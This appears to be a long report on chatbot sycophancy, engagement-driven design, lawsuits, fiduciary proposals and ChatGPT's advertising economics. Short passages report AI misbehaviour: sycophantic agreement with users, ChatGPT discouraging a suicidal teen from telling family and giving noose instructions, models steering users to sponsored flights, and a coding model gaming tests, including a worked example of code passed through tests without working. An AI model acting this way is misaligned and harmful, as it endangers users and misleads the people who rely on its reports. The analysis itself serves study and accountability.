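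Results for single companies vary. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 2.0 an average sycophancy score of 1.43, Gemini 2.5 a score of 1.83, and Gemini 3.0 a score of 1.48, so the third generation undid most of the second's increase. In its own audit, Anthropic reports a small improvement from 1.77 for Claude Opus 5 to 1.60 for Opus 5.5 on a ten-point scale (*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026)). Some older tests are no longer useful. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), three models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on nearly all of a set of earlier sycophancy questions. Models seem to have learned to resist the kinds of flattery that researchers first measured, but they still take the user's side in personal disputes.

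Conlon and Schwardmann also tested whether the market rewards flattery. Their 1,500 participants made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, yet it moved people away from their initial leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because it also told them things they hadn't considered. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82 percent expected the opposite. Participants found the chatbot slightly less useful when it was instructed to flatter more, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again.

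This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred the chatbot that endorsed them. But Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism, in quarrels where people's pride was at stake, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot of it, mostly in decisions where people wanted to get the answer right. Both results could hold if users like a moderate amount of validation, which companies already supply. Competition then wouldn't increase sycophancy much, but it wouldn't remove it either.

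### Lawsuits, investigations and new laws

Adam Raine, a California teenager, killed himself in April 2025 after talking to ChatGPT about suicide for weeks. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions for tying a noose. His parents sued OpenAI that August and asked the court to order age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about methods of suicide. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It has since introduced alerts for parents and software that estimates whether a user is under 18.

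In early 2026 a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Lawyers for the victims say the company put engagement ahead of safety. OpenAI calls the cases heartbreaking and says it keeps improving how ChatGPT responds to distress. It also says nobody yet knows how far chatbots cause such crises rather than accompany them.

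State governments have made a different argument. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on October 14. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that the eight accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. A company can answer such a charge by making its product safer or by making more modest claims about it. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

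The Federal Trade Commission has so far demanded information. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency later called for testimony from Anthropic's executives. According to Axios, Anthropic said the investigation could change how the company designs its models.

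Two early state laws deal directly with companion chatbots. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires them to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, also requires a protocol for responding to suicidal users. For users known to be minors, it adds reminders to take a break and limits on sexual content. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that part.

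A company could obey both laws and do everything the Raines asked for while still choosing its models by how many users return. Meta's settlement with the states over social media similarly limited teenagers' hours but did not change the ranking formula.

### Which pressure moved what

OpenAI probably changed its training target. The company says it limited the influence of user feedback, and GPT-5's lower sycophancy scores are consistent with that. Public ridicule of the April update, along with the reports of delusional users that OpenAI had been receiving since March, explains the change better than lawsuits do. GPT-5 came out almost three weeks before the Raines sued, so lawsuits can't have been the immediate cause. Legal pressure is a more plausible cause of GPT-4o's retirement, for which the victims' lawyers take credit, but by then few people were using the model and OpenAI had a replacement.

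The company did not change its other target, the number of people who return. Turley and Altman both cited competition as the reason to pursue it harder. Users' protests also led the company to make the chatbot warmer.

This does not look like lock-in. OpenAI changed the default model for hundreds of millions of people in one day, and the main difficulty in leaving GPT-4o was the anger of a small group of subscribers. OpenAI kept counting return visits because its managers still wanted growth. They put it ahead of immediate revenue when Altman postponed advertising to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI had made $1.4 trillion in computing commitments and needed a much larger business to pay for them. The current-revenue explanation fits these events only if "current" includes the money a company expects to earn soon.

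### A duty of loyalty

Trustees can't legally put their own interests ahead of those of the people they serve. In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital services similarly, as "information fiduciaries". Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adapts the idea to chatbots that people use for months. Their developers control things that matter to users' welfare, users can't check how they use that control, and the product encourages users to rely on it. Lange argues that designing a chatbot to seem attentive and concerned amounts to a promise to act in the user's interest, regardless of the terms of service.

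Under this duty, what a company measures matters even if nobody gets hurt. A trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture she profits from has broken her duty even if the venture succeeds. In Lange's view, measuring how much users benefit creates no conflict. Measuring their satisfaction is at first only a question of competence, but becomes disloyal if the company knows the measure is failing and won't correct it because that would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or revenue create a conflict of interest from the start.

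On that reading, OpenAI's attention to return visits is a conflict whether or not people return because ChatGPT helps them. The company would first have to try to eliminate the conflict and, if it couldn't, keep the metric from influencing decisions that affect users. Lange suggests separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who train and evaluate models, recording the reasons for each decision, and letting independent reviewers examine them. If OpenAI had done this in April 2025, the people deciding whether to release the update might never have seen that it brought users back more often.

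If separation fails too, the proposal would require the company to stop the activity. This requirement is the hardest part of the proposal to apply. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, but the behavior that brings people back to a chatbot may also be what makes it useful, and Lange concedes that current methods struggle to separate the two. The duty could forbid much of the consumer chatbot business if read strictly, or permit anything a company describes as helpful if read loosely.

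Critics of Balkin's idea, including the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, doubt that anyone could enforce such duties across a huge platform, and worry that the label would replace stronger measures such as competition law. Lange responds by narrowing the proposal to long-term relationships with chatbots and presenting it as a standard for how companies organize themselves rather than a right to sue. These changes make the proposal easier to adopt, but leave open who would make an unwilling company comply.

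### Training on what happens weeks later

A reviewer checking for loyalty would need some measure of whether users benefit. Anderson and colleagues want companies to build such a measure and train on it, in at least one mode that users can choose. They give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a date who has stopped replying has lost interest. "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, and rating each answer separately would not penalize it. Over several weeks, though, that answer can keep the person from facing the truth.

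They describe three kinds of training signal, from cheapest to most expensive. A company could score each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as encouraging the user to consider another person's view. It could train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, and use the predictions as rewards. Chai did something similar in 2023, except that its model predicted whether the user would keep typing. Or the company could ask people weeks later about regret or progress toward their goals, and train the chatbot to prefer the kinds of conversations that had turned out well.

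Delayed outcomes are hard to train a model on. Suppose a less flattering model raises people's satisfaction with life after a month by 0.02 points, on a scale where individuals typically vary by 1 point. With 20,000 people in each of two groups, chance alone typically produces a gap of 0.01 points, so a company could just detect the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for OpenAI to choose between two finished models this way. Training is much harder, because someone who received 300 answers during the month provides one score for all of them, and a new job or a breakup may have affected that score more than any answer did.

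A model that predicts outcomes would score every answer, but the score would be another proxy, and a chatbot could learn to produce conversations that merely look like the ones that turned out well. Self-reports can also mislead, because a person who has heard for a month that all their decisions were right may report little regret. YouTube's satisfaction surveys had a similar weakness, since viewers who enjoyed false videos could report being satisfied.

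Anderson and colleagues discuss two further objections, privacy and paternalism. Follow-up questions collect sensitive information, and any definition of a good outcome involves a judgment about how people should live. They propose making the mode optional, collecting as little information as possible, explaining each challenge to the user, and letting the user overrule it. But the people who most need a chatbot that disagrees with them may be the least likely to turn it on. Anderson and colleagues also acknowledge that companies with retention targets earn more from continued use even when a user would be better off with less.

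## Where the money comes from in 2026: advertising, business customers and the dropped plan for erotica

Chatbot companies earn money from advertising, flat subscriptions, usage-based billing and contracts with businesses. OpenAI uses all four, and none ties its revenue directly to improving users' lives. Much of the public argument in 2026 was about advertising in ChatGPT, but advertising brought in far less than OpenAI's business customers did.

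| Revenue model | What earns the company more | What the company has reason to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Questions about things people might buy, and clicks on ads | Conversations that advertisers don't want to appear beside |
| Flat subscription | Members who renew | Very heavy use, because each answer costs computing time |
| Billing by use | More tokens | Short answers, unless customers compare their bills |
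| Business contract | Finished work that the customer can check | Mistakes that the customer will notice |

Suppose someone with a sore knee asks a chatbot which running shoes to buy, and the best advice is to rest for two weeks. An advertising business earns something if they click on a shoe ad. A company that bills by the token earns more from a comparison of ten shoes than from one sentence about rest. A subscription company earns the same this month whatever the chatbot says, and may gain later if the user remembers the advice as good. This possible later gain comes closest to rewarding wellbeing, but it depends on the user noticing that the advice helped.

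### ChatGPT begins to carry ads

In 2024 Sam Altman called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling". *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) cites this remark and links his later change of mind to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026.

OpenAI announced the change on January 16, 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*. It promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that people could always pay for a version without ads. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI had said the same in August 2025, and neither statement ruled out optimizing for daily return visits.

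The first test began in the United States on February 9, for adults on the free tier and on Go, which costs $8 a month. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. A lower limit matters less to someone who writes twice a day than to someone who writes fifty times, so the people who see ads are probably heavier users than those who opt out.

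At first OpenAI worked directly with a small group of advertisers. On April 21 it began selling ads by the click, according to Battelle's *Your Conversations With AI Are Now On Sale* (2026), and in May it opened a self-service tool to smaller businesses. By August 31 its ad revenue had reached a run rate of $1 billion, and most campaigns paid by the click or aimed at an outcome such as a purchase (OpenAI, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, 2026).

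How OpenAI charges for ads affects what it gains from extra use. Suppose an ad appears 10,000 times and gets 50 clicks. OpenAI earns $200 if it charges $20 per thousand views, or $150 if it charges $3 per click. If people then talk to ChatGPT twice as much, but the extra conversations produce no clicks, the income from views doubles to $400 while the income from clicks stays at $150. Charging per click therefore gives OpenAI less reason to prolong conversations and more reason to find people who are ready to buy.

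OpenAI also had more ad space than it could sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI turned to two companies whose software places ads across many websites. While space goes unsold, another hour of use adds to OpenAI's computing bill but may not add advertising revenue. Extra time on ChatGPT doesn't yet reliably mean extra ads, as it does on a social media feed.

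Some other companies were moving in a similar direction. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) surveyed official documents in May 2026 and found that companies were generally cautious, labeling ads and keeping them separate from the answer. Google was selling ads in its AI search results, but the survey found no documented advertising product in Grok, DeepSeek or Google's own Gemini app. It also notes that the systems in use are adapted from existing ones for selling views, clicks and campaigns. If chatbot advertising develops problems, some of them may come from web advertising.

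### How an ad is chosen

OpenAI described its ad system in some detail in October 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarizes the steps:

1. Software turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and looks for ads with similar ones.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
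3. Other software checks whether each ad is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. It also removes duplicates and keeps campaigns within their budgets.
4. An auction decides which ad wins and what the advertiser pays.
5. A final check can block an ad that seems inappropriate or arrives too late.

The winning ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction that a separate model writes. If the user has left personalization on, the system can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT, including past chats.

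OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, calls the auction "relevance-weighted" and "second-price". OpenAI doesn't give the formula, but auctions of this type usually multiply each bid by a relevance score, much as Google's does. If a meal-kit company bids $3 a click with a relevance score of 0.8, its total is 2.4. A knife maker that bids $4 with a score of 0.5 has a total of 2.0 and loses. The meal-kit company pays just enough to match the knife maker's total, 2.0 / 0.8, or $2.50 a click.

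In one published step, OpenAI uses a model post-trained to nominate ads. But OpenAI keeps its advertising models and code separate from the system that writes answers, and according to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's podcast, the answering model has no information about which ad the user will see. So nothing OpenAI has published connects advertising revenue to the reward signal for ChatGPT's answers.

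This separation protects against the crudest kind of bias, in which a shoe company pays and the chatbot praises its shoes. It protects less well against selection through A/B tests, because OpenAI could still release whichever version of ChatGPT led users to click on more ads. No published evidence suggests that OpenAI does this, and its promise that answers are "optimized based on what's most helpful to you" seems to forbid it.

 

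A company can also bias a model's recommendations without any training. Wu and colleagues gave 23 leading models instructions that gently favored a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative, and most of the models recommended it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), which re-examines that experiment, found that users could defeat the sponsored recommendations in twelve models with a short request for a table, though this only helps people who suspect the recommendations may be biased.

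Ads are also becoming harder to tell apart from answers. In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots that a business pays for and users can talk to after clicking an ad (OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*). ChatGPT's own answer stays separate, but the conversation with the sponsored agent is an ad.

### Hitzig's resignation and OpenAI's answer

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked for two years at OpenAI on how it built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ad test began. In a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, she said that she didn't consider ads unethical and that AI was expensive to run, but she objected to OpenAI's strategy. She wrote that users had created "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", partly because they didn't think they were talking to anyone with something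 to sell. They had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thought advertising built on this archive could manipulate them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she also doubted that OpenAI would keep its promises.

Her argument is mainly a prediction, so it could still be right even though the first ads were unobjectionable. Google's early ads were also clearly labeled and separate from its search results, but two decades later its advertising managers were pressing for more queries.

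The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights raised a different concern, that users can't tell whether OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to favor a product because they can't inspect its training. It wants independent audits and a strict separation between the staff who optimize ads and those who align the models. Lange's duty of loyalty would lead to a similar separation.

OpenAI replied to such concerns with its own measurements. In March it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said few users dismissed the ads. In August it said its measures of trust and relevance had remained strong. It gave no figures. Trust surveys also can't detect the harm that NYU Stern's center describes, because people would keep trusting an answer if they couldn't see the bias in it.

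OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated on November 20, exclude ads from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or are about grief, loneliness, relationship distress or serious money trouble. If the rules work, someone who talks to ChatGPT all night about a breakup uses OpenAI's computing time without bringing in ad revenue, whereas a night of scrolling on a social network would be full of ads. ChatGPT's advertising therefore gives OpenAI little direct reason to encourage the attachment that companion apps sell.

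The rules depend on software recognizing such conversations, and OpenAI earns more when the software classifies a doubtful case as ordinary. The rules also govern where an ad appears, while Hitzig was partly concerned about what the company knows. If a user leaves personalization on, the system may use earlier chats to help choose an ad that appears in a harmless conversation about recipes.

Battelle, a writer on the technology industry, makes the boldest prediction, that the incentives of advertising will "forever imprint the fabric of our interactions with AI". This resembles the strong version of the claim that the first paying customers fix what a technology is optimized for, except that advertisers were not OpenAI's first paying customers. By February 2026, developers had been paying OpenAI for more than five years and subscribers for three. If advertisers do reshape ChatGPT, that will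 be evidence that a new source of revenue can change what an existing product is optimized for.

### What an ad visit is worth to a shop

The best evidence on whether the ads work comes from a working paper by the economists Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze, who followed 1,898 online shops from June 2025 to August 2026. They used the ads' staggered launch, as Rijo (2026) describes in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*. Ads reached the United States in February, Australia, Canada and New Zealand in April, Britain, Japan and South Korea in June, and Brazil and Mexico in August. The European Union served as the comparison group because it had no ads until two days after the data ended.

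| Visits from | Share that led to a purchase | Revenue per visit | Revenue per dollar of advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT ads | 0.37% | $0.89 | $0.52 |
| Google search ads | 1.17% | $2.45 | $3.40 |

The last column comes from Frankfurt School of Finance & Management's *ChatGPT advertising delivers more than six times less value for money than Google Ads* (2026). For ChatGPT, it assumes $1.72 a click, which is what the largest publicly known account paid. A ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents (0.89 / 3.40) to match Google's return. OpenAI's guide recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5.

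ChatGPT's ads earned less per visit than Google's because a smaller share of visitors bought anything. Those who bought spent about as much as Google's buyers. Dividing revenue per visit by the purchase rate gives roughly $240 an order for ChatGPT and $209 for Google. Visitors who followed ChatGPT's unpaid recommendations bought far more often than those who came through its ads, 2.21 percent of the time before ads arrived (von Hoffman (2026), in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*).

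Of the 102 advertisers with complete data, 82 percent recorded no purchase from their ChatGPT ads, a finding that press coverage emphasized. The figure may mostly reflect small trial campaigns. At a purchase rate of 0.37 percent, a shop that got only 50 visits would have an 83 percent chance of selling nothing.

The study is early, and the ads have changed since. In October OpenAI added a visual format and more tools for measuring results (OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026)). OpenAI reports that one online shop earned three dollars for each dollar it spent over 28 days. But OpenAI chose that example, and the shop's return is still below the average that Kaiser and Schulze found for Google.

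### The pressure to make ads work better

Advertising brings in about $1 a year per free user, while computing for that user costs about $5. OpenAI's projections for 2030 assume $102 billion in advertising revenue, or about $40 per free user. If all the revenue came from clicks, each free user would have to click this often in a year:

| Advertising revenue per free user | Clicks a year at $1.72 | Clicks a year at $0.26 |
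|---|---|---|
| $1 (now) | 0.6 | 4 |
| $5 (covers computing) | 3 | 19 |
| $40 (projected for 2030) | 23 | 154 |

Three clicks a year would be enough only if advertisers keep paying over six times what a click appears to be worth to them. If the price fell to 26 cents a click, OpenAI would need almost three clicks a week from every free user to reach its 2030 figure.

OpenAI could try to make clicks more valuable by choosing ads better or by showing them only to people who are about to buy. Neither has to harm users. It could also get more people to ask commercial questions, or place products inside the answers, where unpaid recommendations already do well. Schulze expects placing products in answers to make ads more effective and to damage trust in ChatGPT. OpenAI has promised not to do this, though it has also said it will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

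Kaiser and Schulze found that ChatGPT sent 6 to 8 percent fewer unpaid visitors to shops after it began showing ads. Those who still came bought at the same rate as before. Perhaps some people clicked on an ad instead of a recommendation, or grew warier of links in general. The result doesn't show that OpenAI changed ChatGPT's answers to favor advertisers.

Subscriptions limit how much advertising OpenAI can add. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a chatbot company that decides at each question whether to show an ad, while the user decides whether to stay or try a competitor. An ad earns money immediately, but repeated ads can drive users away, and answers without ads can build demand for a subscription. On ChatGPT's figures, losing a small share of subscriptions could cancel the gain from more ads. If more ads raised annual revenue per free user from $1 to $2 but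 deterred one user in 240 from buying a $20 monthly subscription, the extra $240 from ads would only replace the $240 lost in subscriptions.

### Business customers overtake consumers

OpenAI took in about $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. ChatGPT reportedly had 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers that October, about 4 percent of its weekly users. At $20 a month, they would pay $8.4 billion a year. Advertising's $1 billion annual run rate is small compared with either figure.

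In August 2026 OpenAI's revenue from businesses overtook its revenue from consumers. Under the current-revenue explanation, OpenAI should be shifting its targets towards what businesses want. This needn't change ChatGPT's personality much, because OpenAI can tune separate versions for businesses and consumers. Klem and Peters's tests are consistent with this, since three of the four companies' models were less sycophantic through the API than in the consumer app. OpenAI could keep optimizing the consumer app for daily visits even as consumers became the smaller part of its business.

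Anthropic has depended on business customers for longer. It earns most of its revenue from companies and developers, many of whom use its Claude models to write software. Claude carries no ads. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that even separate, labeled ads would give it a reason to get people to use Claude for longer and return more often, and that the most useful conversation might be a short one. It also said it would explain why if it ever changed this policy.

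This position cost Anthropic less than it would have cost OpenAI, which has over a billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing. It was also good marketing in the same month that ChatGPT's ads appeared. It doesn't prove that a company can do without ads indefinitely. An October headline in EconoTimes, citing the Wall Street Journal and Reuters, reported $16.3 billion in revenue and a loss of $80.7 billion from a draft of Anthropic's stock-market filing. That loss is a poor guide to cash flow, because accounting losses can include non-cash changes in the value of a company's own securities. But a company that needs new investors has to show them how it can profit, and advertising is one of the few ways it could make money from free users.

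### What coding and business customers reward

A business that buys a coding model wants working software and has little use for flattery. It can often check the result by running tests, which are harder to influence with flattery than a user's thumbs-up.

Passing a test is still only a proxy for writing code that works. Suppose a company pays $10 for each of 100 programming tasks that passes its tests. One model completes 70 and reports that it couldn't do the other 30. A second model completes 65 and gets another 20 through the tests with code that doesn't work. The company pays $700 for the first model's work and $850 for the second's. If each hidden fault later costs $50 to find and repair, the company spends another $1,000 on the second model's work. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model sometimes did something similar, writing code to satisfy particular tests instead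 of solving the general problem.

Billing by use has a different flaw, which is that a model's maker earns more when the model uses more tokens for the same job. At $10 per million tokens, a model that fixes a fault with 200,000 tokens earns its maker $2, while one that takes 500,000 earns $5. A customer who compares bills will choose the first. But many customers compare only success rates, and longer reasoning often does improve the work, so they may find it hard to tell useful tokens from waste.

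The larger problem for wellbeing is that the person who pays may not be the person who talks to the chatbot. An employer that buys an assistant may judge it by output even if the staff find it exhausting. A shop that pays for a Sponsored Agent wants it to sell to the people who use it. In El and Zou's experiments, models trained to win over an audience usually made more false claims, a result more relevant to that agent than to a programmer's assistant. Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, calls the conflict between serving users and serving advertisers a "dual-alignment problem" (Digiday). Many business contracts create the same conflict between users and paying customers, even without advertising.

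### The erotica plan

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December, saying OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults". Two months earlier he had cited the lack of a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT as an example of the company giving up growth for the sake of its users. OpenAI delayed the launch into 2026 and dropped the plan in March. Press reports said it did so because staff and investors were concerned about the effects of sexual chatbots and because it wanted to concentrate on its main products.

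OpenAI also had good commercial reasons to drop the plan. Replika's experience suggested that people would pay for erotic conversation, but also that some would become dependent on it. OpenAI was already defending lawsuits over users' mental health, and its age-estimation software was bound to let some teenagers through. Its ad policies exclude sexual conversations, so erotica on free accounts would have used computing time without earning any advertising revenue. Subscribers might have paid for it, but OpenAI was about to earn more from businesses than from consumers and had to consider those business customers too.

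The clearest departure from the story told about earlier media is the order in which customers arrived. In Coopersmith's account, buyers of pornography come first and the mainstream market follows. OpenAI already had a mainstream market of hundreds of millions of users when it considered adult content, so it could turn it down without risking the business.

The decision shows only that the largest seller didn't want to meet the demand for erotica, not that demand was weak. OpenAI could change its mind again. It banned adult content for developers in 2021, and four years later its chief executive announced a plan to allow erotica.

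### Who still sells companions

Smaller companies still offer AI companions. Replika sells subscriptions, while Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie have also carried ads. Among larger companies, Meta lets people create characters inside its apps, and Elon Musk's xAI added flirtatious companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. Character.AI, once the best known of the companies specializing in companions, has sold its platform in bankruptcy proceedings.

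Chai's run rate of over $100 million in July 2026 was about a tenth of what ChatGPT's ads were bringing in that August, and about half a percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue. That is too little to give OpenAI or Anthropic much reason to copy Chai. OpenAI's policies also bar adult companion apps from buying ads in ChatGPT, so they can't become a source of ad revenue for it.
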